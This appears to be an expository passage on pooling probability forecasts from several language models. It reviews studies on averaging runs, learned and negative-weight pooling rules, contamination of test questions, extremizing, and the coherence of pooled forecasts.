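A language model can answer a question such as "Will Discord announce a stock market listing before July 1?" with a probability, so anyone can collect forecasts to pool by asking several models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes an early test from 2024, in which Schoenegger and colleagues asked 12 models 31 tournament questions. The median of the models' answers did not differ significantly in accuracy from the forecast of 925 people.

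Language models from different companies have less in common than the members of a deep ensemble, but they learn from much of the same public text, so their information overlaps to an unknown degree. An aggregator can't safely treat their forecasts as independent evidence or as copies of one opinion.

### Repeated forecasts from one model

A language model's forecast varies from one run to the next because the model picks its words partly at random. If it can search the web, it may also find different articles each time. Suppose its forecasts for a question have mean m and variance v across runs, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average of n independent runs then has an expected Brier score of

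(m − x)² + v/n.

Averaging five runs removes 80% of the variance v, and averaging ten removes 90%. More runs don't reduce the first term, the error in the model's average answer, which only a different model or better information can reduce.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a model search the news separately and each give a forecast. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and other public sources, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and the average of ten had 0.1140. By the formula, v is about 0.0047, so a typical run differs from the model's average answer by about 7 percentage points. Averaging unlimited runs would improve the score by only another 0.0005.

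The median of the ten runs did about as well as the average. Asking a language model to read the ten forecasts and write a better one gave a worse score, 0.1168, because the model put too much weight on outliers. Alur and colleagues had more success with a "supervisor" that looked for disagreements among the runs and searched for facts to settle them. Its forecast replaced the average only when it was highly confident, and this procedure scored 0.1125. The procedure is more than a pooling rule because its result also depends on new evidence.

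### Forecasts from different models

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked how to allocate five forecasts per question. They collected three forecasts from each of five models on each of 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The models were four general ones (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained on other forecasting questions.

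They then scored all 101 ways of averaging five forecasts with at most three from any model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On their scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Grok 4, the best combination scored 1.7 points lower, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. Excluding the specially trained model lowered the best score by 0.6 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that other models could easily replace either one.

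This fits the earlier result that a linear pool's Brier score is better than its members' average score by exactly the spread of their forecasts. A model that often disagrees with the others adds more to that spread. But the evidence is weak, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They consider the order of the models' contributions robust and the exact sizes only rough, but they give no margins of error, so the order could also be partly luck.

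### How similar the models' errors are

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how much the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro overlap, using their forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors (forecast minus outcome) was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured this way correlate even when forecasters share no evidence. If an event happens, every forecast below 1 is too low, so all the errors have the same sign. In the two-signal example, where the signals' errors are independent, the correlation between the forecasters' errors is 0.64.

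The models' disagreement better indicates how much pooling can help. Spiro reports Brier scores of 0.183 for GPT-4o, 0.161 for Claude and 0.182 for Gemini. Together with the reported correlations and average errors, these scores imply that an equal-weight average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150. That is better than any single model and 0.026 better than their average score, close to the gain of 0.029 in the two-signal example. The human forecasters on Metaculus still did far better, at 0.084.

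Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. On average, the three models' probabilities of "yes" were too high by 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140, so their equal-weight average was too high by 0.110.

### Two weaker models against a stronger one

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* is the largest study of pooled language model forecasts. It covers forecasts that 70 models made on ForecastBench from July 2024 to June 2026. The models fall into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, and the members of each group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. The study tests whether two models that are each less accurate than the best model in their group can together match it. There are 1,121 such pairs.

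For each pair, half of the questions served to fit the pooling rule and the other half to test it. The learned linear rule is

q = min(1, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂),

where the coefficients can't be negative but need not sum to 1. The learned log-odds rule adds the two forecasts' log-odds with fitted coefficients and converts the total back to a probability. In the table, "success" means a Brier score on the test questions at least as good as the best single model's.

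| | Groups with at least one successful pair | Successful pairs | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Average of probabilities | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Each of the 11 successful groups contains a good pair, but this doesn't show that an aggregator could have identified it before the outcomes were known. The count uses the pair in each group that did best on the test questions. A pair picked at random would have succeeded 28% of the time with the learned linear rule and 6% of the time with a plain average. However, the test questions also determined which single model was best, which makes success harder.

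Larger pools helped little. The learned linear rule succeeded in 12 groups with three models and in 11 with four or five. It did especially well on finance questions, where the best single models had Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. On political questions the best models scored 0.075 to 0.111, which left less room for improvement.

### What the learned coefficients do

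The learned linear rule isn't a linear pool unless its coefficients sum to 1. In the seven groups with the newest models, the coefficients of the best pairs sum to between 0.99 and 1.06. In the other nine groups they sum to between 0.66 and 0.80, which lowers every forecast. For example, in one group of older models the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a coefficient of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with 0.23. If both models forecast 0.6, the rule gives 0.41, and even if both forecast 1, it gives only 0.68.

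A rule of this kind can correct models that predict "yes" too often, as Spiro's three did. A plain average can't, and neither can the learned log-odds rule, which leaves two forecasts of 0.5 at 0.5. In the group just described, the linear rule beat the log-odds rule for all 28 pairs. The best single model had a Brier score of 0.180, the best log-odds pair 0.173 and the best linear pair 0.152.

The five groups with the clearest gains are all among the nine with low coefficients. Another version of the study required 4,000 shared questions, which left mostly older models. In that version, the coefficients of every best linear pair summed to less than 0.8, and the learned linear rule succeeded with 67% of pairs, compared with 12% for the plain average. Much of the linear rule's advantage over averaging therefore probably comes from correcting a bias that the models share, and less from combining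 the different information in their forecasts.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* partly tests this explanation by correcting each weaker model separately with Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. The best corrected model matched the group's best model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. So pooling seems to add something that correction alone can't. The comparison favors the pairs, though, because an average group had about 70 pairs to choose from and only 12 weaker models.

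The study also measured expected calibration error (ECE). Plain averaging gave an ECE no higher than either member's for 42% of pairs, and the learned linear rule did so for 63%. Plain averaging therefore often failed to improve calibration, as the theory allows. The learned linear rule matched or beat the ECE of the group's best model for 69% of pairs, and plain averaging did so for 24%. The learned rule's coefficients were chosen for their Brier score, so the improvement in calibration was a side effect.

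### Negative weights

Douven gave 15 models, none of which could search the web, questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended. Douven fitted a logistic regression on 160 earlier questions. This method multiplies each model's probability by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability.

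On the 94 questions, the logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.264 for a small neural network trained on the same forecasts. The plain average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, which is better than the average and only slightly worse than the regression. It would have achieved about seven eighths of the regression's improvement over the average. The regression was closer to the truth than the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few large differences.

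Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the pooled probability falls when one of these nine becomes more confident in the event. This can be sensible. If one model's forecasts reflect both good evidence and a popular rumor, while another's reflect only the rumor, subtracting some of the second forecast from the first removes part of the rumor's influence.

Douven argues that the regression exploits differences of this kind in the models' errors. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48), and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

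A search for simple formulas that imitate the neural network produced one that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to the difference z. This scored 0.243, nearly as well as the regression with all 15 models. Because the difference lies between −1 and 1, the formula always gives a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, so much of its success may come from avoiding extreme forecasts. Unlike any average, it also fails to preserve unanimity, since it gives 0.5 when both models give 0.95.

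### Contamination

Researchers usually test forecasters on questions whose answers are already known, and a language model may have seen those answers. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The model's training data may include the outcome, or the model may retrieve evidence from after the supposed date of the forecast.

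Douven found signs of the first route in every model with enough questions to check. The models were right 5 to 26 percentage points more often on questions that had resolved before their training data ended. The average of five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than the average of ten large ones on the original 208 questions, but only 9% higher on the 94 clean questions. The models' accuracy rankings on the two sets had a correlation of just 0.53.

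Contamination is a particular problem for learned weights, because a model that has memorized the answers to old questions gets a larger weight than its accuracy on new ones justifies. Douven's regression had this problem, since many of its 160 training questions had resolved before some models' training data ended. Equal weights avoid it, although contamination still makes the pool's past record look better than it should.

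Spiro tried to remove contaminated questions without relying on dates, by dropping every question on which all three models were right and gave a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. This removed 27% of the questions, and Claude's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. Some of the dropped questions were probably easy, so the filter also removed correct forecasts that didn't depend on contamination. Keeping only questions that resolved after the models' training data ended is a cleaner test.

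Alur and colleagues studied the second route, because their system searches the web. They estimate that 1.65% of its search results revealed something from after the forecast date. When they replaced the system's forecast with 0.5 on every question that had at least five suspicious results, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166.

They also tested the system on prediction markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 that closed soon afterward, the system scored 0.100 and the market prices 0.111, a difference too small to be reliable with so few questions. Without web search, the system scored 0.361. This suggests that the models in Douven's study scored poorly largely because they lacked recent news, which no pooling rule can supply.

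### How far to extremize

Averaging ten runs improved the AIA Forecaster's score by 0.0042. Extremizing the average improved it by a further 0.0064, to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues extremized the average by multiplying its log-odds by √3, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed. This multiplication moves a forecast of 0.7 to 0.81.

The usual reason to extremize is that the forecasters have separate evidence, but that may explain little of this gain, since all ten runs come from the same model. Alur and colleagues think that language models hedge toward 0.5, probably because of training on human feedback. They describe a model giving 0.6 to events whose true probability is around 0.85. If so, extremizing corrects an underconfidence that each run already has.

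The fitted coefficients in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* suggest that most of the best pairs of models needed little or no extremizing. In the log-odds rule for two models, coefficients that sum to 1 mean no extremizing, while a sum of 2 corresponds to treating the models' evidence as entirely separate. The sums for the best pairs in the 16 groups range from 0.76 to 1.58. Seven are below 1, which moves the pool toward 0.5, and only two are above 1.1.

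A sum of 1 doesn't show how much the models' information overlaps, because two calibrated models with the same evidence would produce it, but so could two overconfident models with different evidence. Without access to news, Douven's models were so overconfident that their average needed to move toward 50%. Multiplying its log-odds by √3 would have moved it further from 50% and probably made it worse.

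The right correction therefore depends on the models and what they can search, so an aggregator has to measure it on similar questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted the multiplier on ForecastBench itself, leaving out each question in turn, the score was 0.1071. When they fitted it on a different benchmark, the score was 0.1104, worse than with the fixed value of √3.

### When the best model is hard to beat

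Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that pooling rarely helped. They took 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked language models which project in each pair would raise more. They used each model's answers to rank all 30 projects, then compared the ranking with the final amounts raised. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74, and the best human investor had 0.45.

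Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked the projects better than a pool of the three best models, a pool of all 20 models, or a pool of the models and the people. The only pool that did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro combined it with GPT-5 Mini, which had a correlation of 0.71 on its own. The pair's correlation was 0.77, but with 30 projects the improvement was not statistically significant.

These pools combine rankings instead of probabilities, so the guarantees for convex scores don't apply, but a similar trade-off between accuracy and disagreement does. Suppose we put two rankings on the same scale and average them. If their correlations with the outcome are r₁ and r₂, and their correlation with each other is ρ, the average has a correlation with the outcome of roughly

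(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ).

If the two rankings have values of 0.74 and 0.71, their average beats the better one whenever ρ is below about 0.92. If the values are 0.74 and 0.45, ρ has to be below about 0.29, which is unlikely for two competent rankings of the same projects. The actual combination of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor reached 0.67.

Csaszar and colleagues conclude that selecting the best model is better than averaging, but they identified the best model after seeing the outcomes. In a second test with 26 new projects, the models' ranking correlated only about 0.54 with their ranking in the first. Someone who has to choose in advance may well pick a model that turns out to be mediocre, and averaging guards against that.

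A less accurate forecaster can improve a pool if it adds information the other lacks. On 1,610 questions from an active prediction market, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. Alur and colleagues fitted a linear pool that gave the market two thirds of the weight, and it scored 0.106. On 76 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster was better than the market, and adding the market price worsened its score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.079.

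### Related questions and shared news

The studies above score each question separately. None reports whether the pooled forecasts for related questions are consistent with each other, and there seems to be no published test of this. Paleka and colleagues developed consistency checks for language model forecasters in 2025, and researchers could also apply such checks to pools.

We have seen that extremizing each question separately can make coherent forecasts incoherent, and the learned rules can do the same. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and two models both give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If we apply each method to one candidate at a time, the pooled probabilities have these totals:

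| Method | Total for the three candidates |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 |
| Average, then log-odds times √3 | 0.76 |
| Learned linear, coefficients 0.45 and 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Douven's two-model formula | 1.5 |

This makes the methods' results unsafe to combine or bet on, but it isn't a problem if the only aim is a good Brier score on single questions.

Real language models may give incoherent forecasts even before pooling, and averaging should then help. If one model's probabilities for the three candidates sum to 1.2 and another's sum to 0.9, the equal-weight average sums to 1.05, which is closer to 1 than either. ForecastBench data could show how large this effect is. Some of its questions ask about combinations such as "rain in both cities" and "rain in city A but not in city B", whose probabilities should add up to the probability of rain in city A.

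No one seems to have tested whether pooled language model forecasts respond correctly to shared news. A researcher could ask several models for the probability of an event, show them all the same article and ask again. The change in the pooled forecast would show how strongly the pool reacts. To find out how strongly it should react, the researcher would also have to ask the models, before showing them the article, how likely such news would be if the event were going to happen and how likely if it weren't.

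This test matters most for extremized pools. If an article doubles every model's odds, a pool that multiplies the average log-odds by √3 raises its odds by a factor of 3.3. The pool overreacts if the models judged the article correctly, but its response may be about right if they hedge in response to news as much as Alur and colleagues think they hedge in general.
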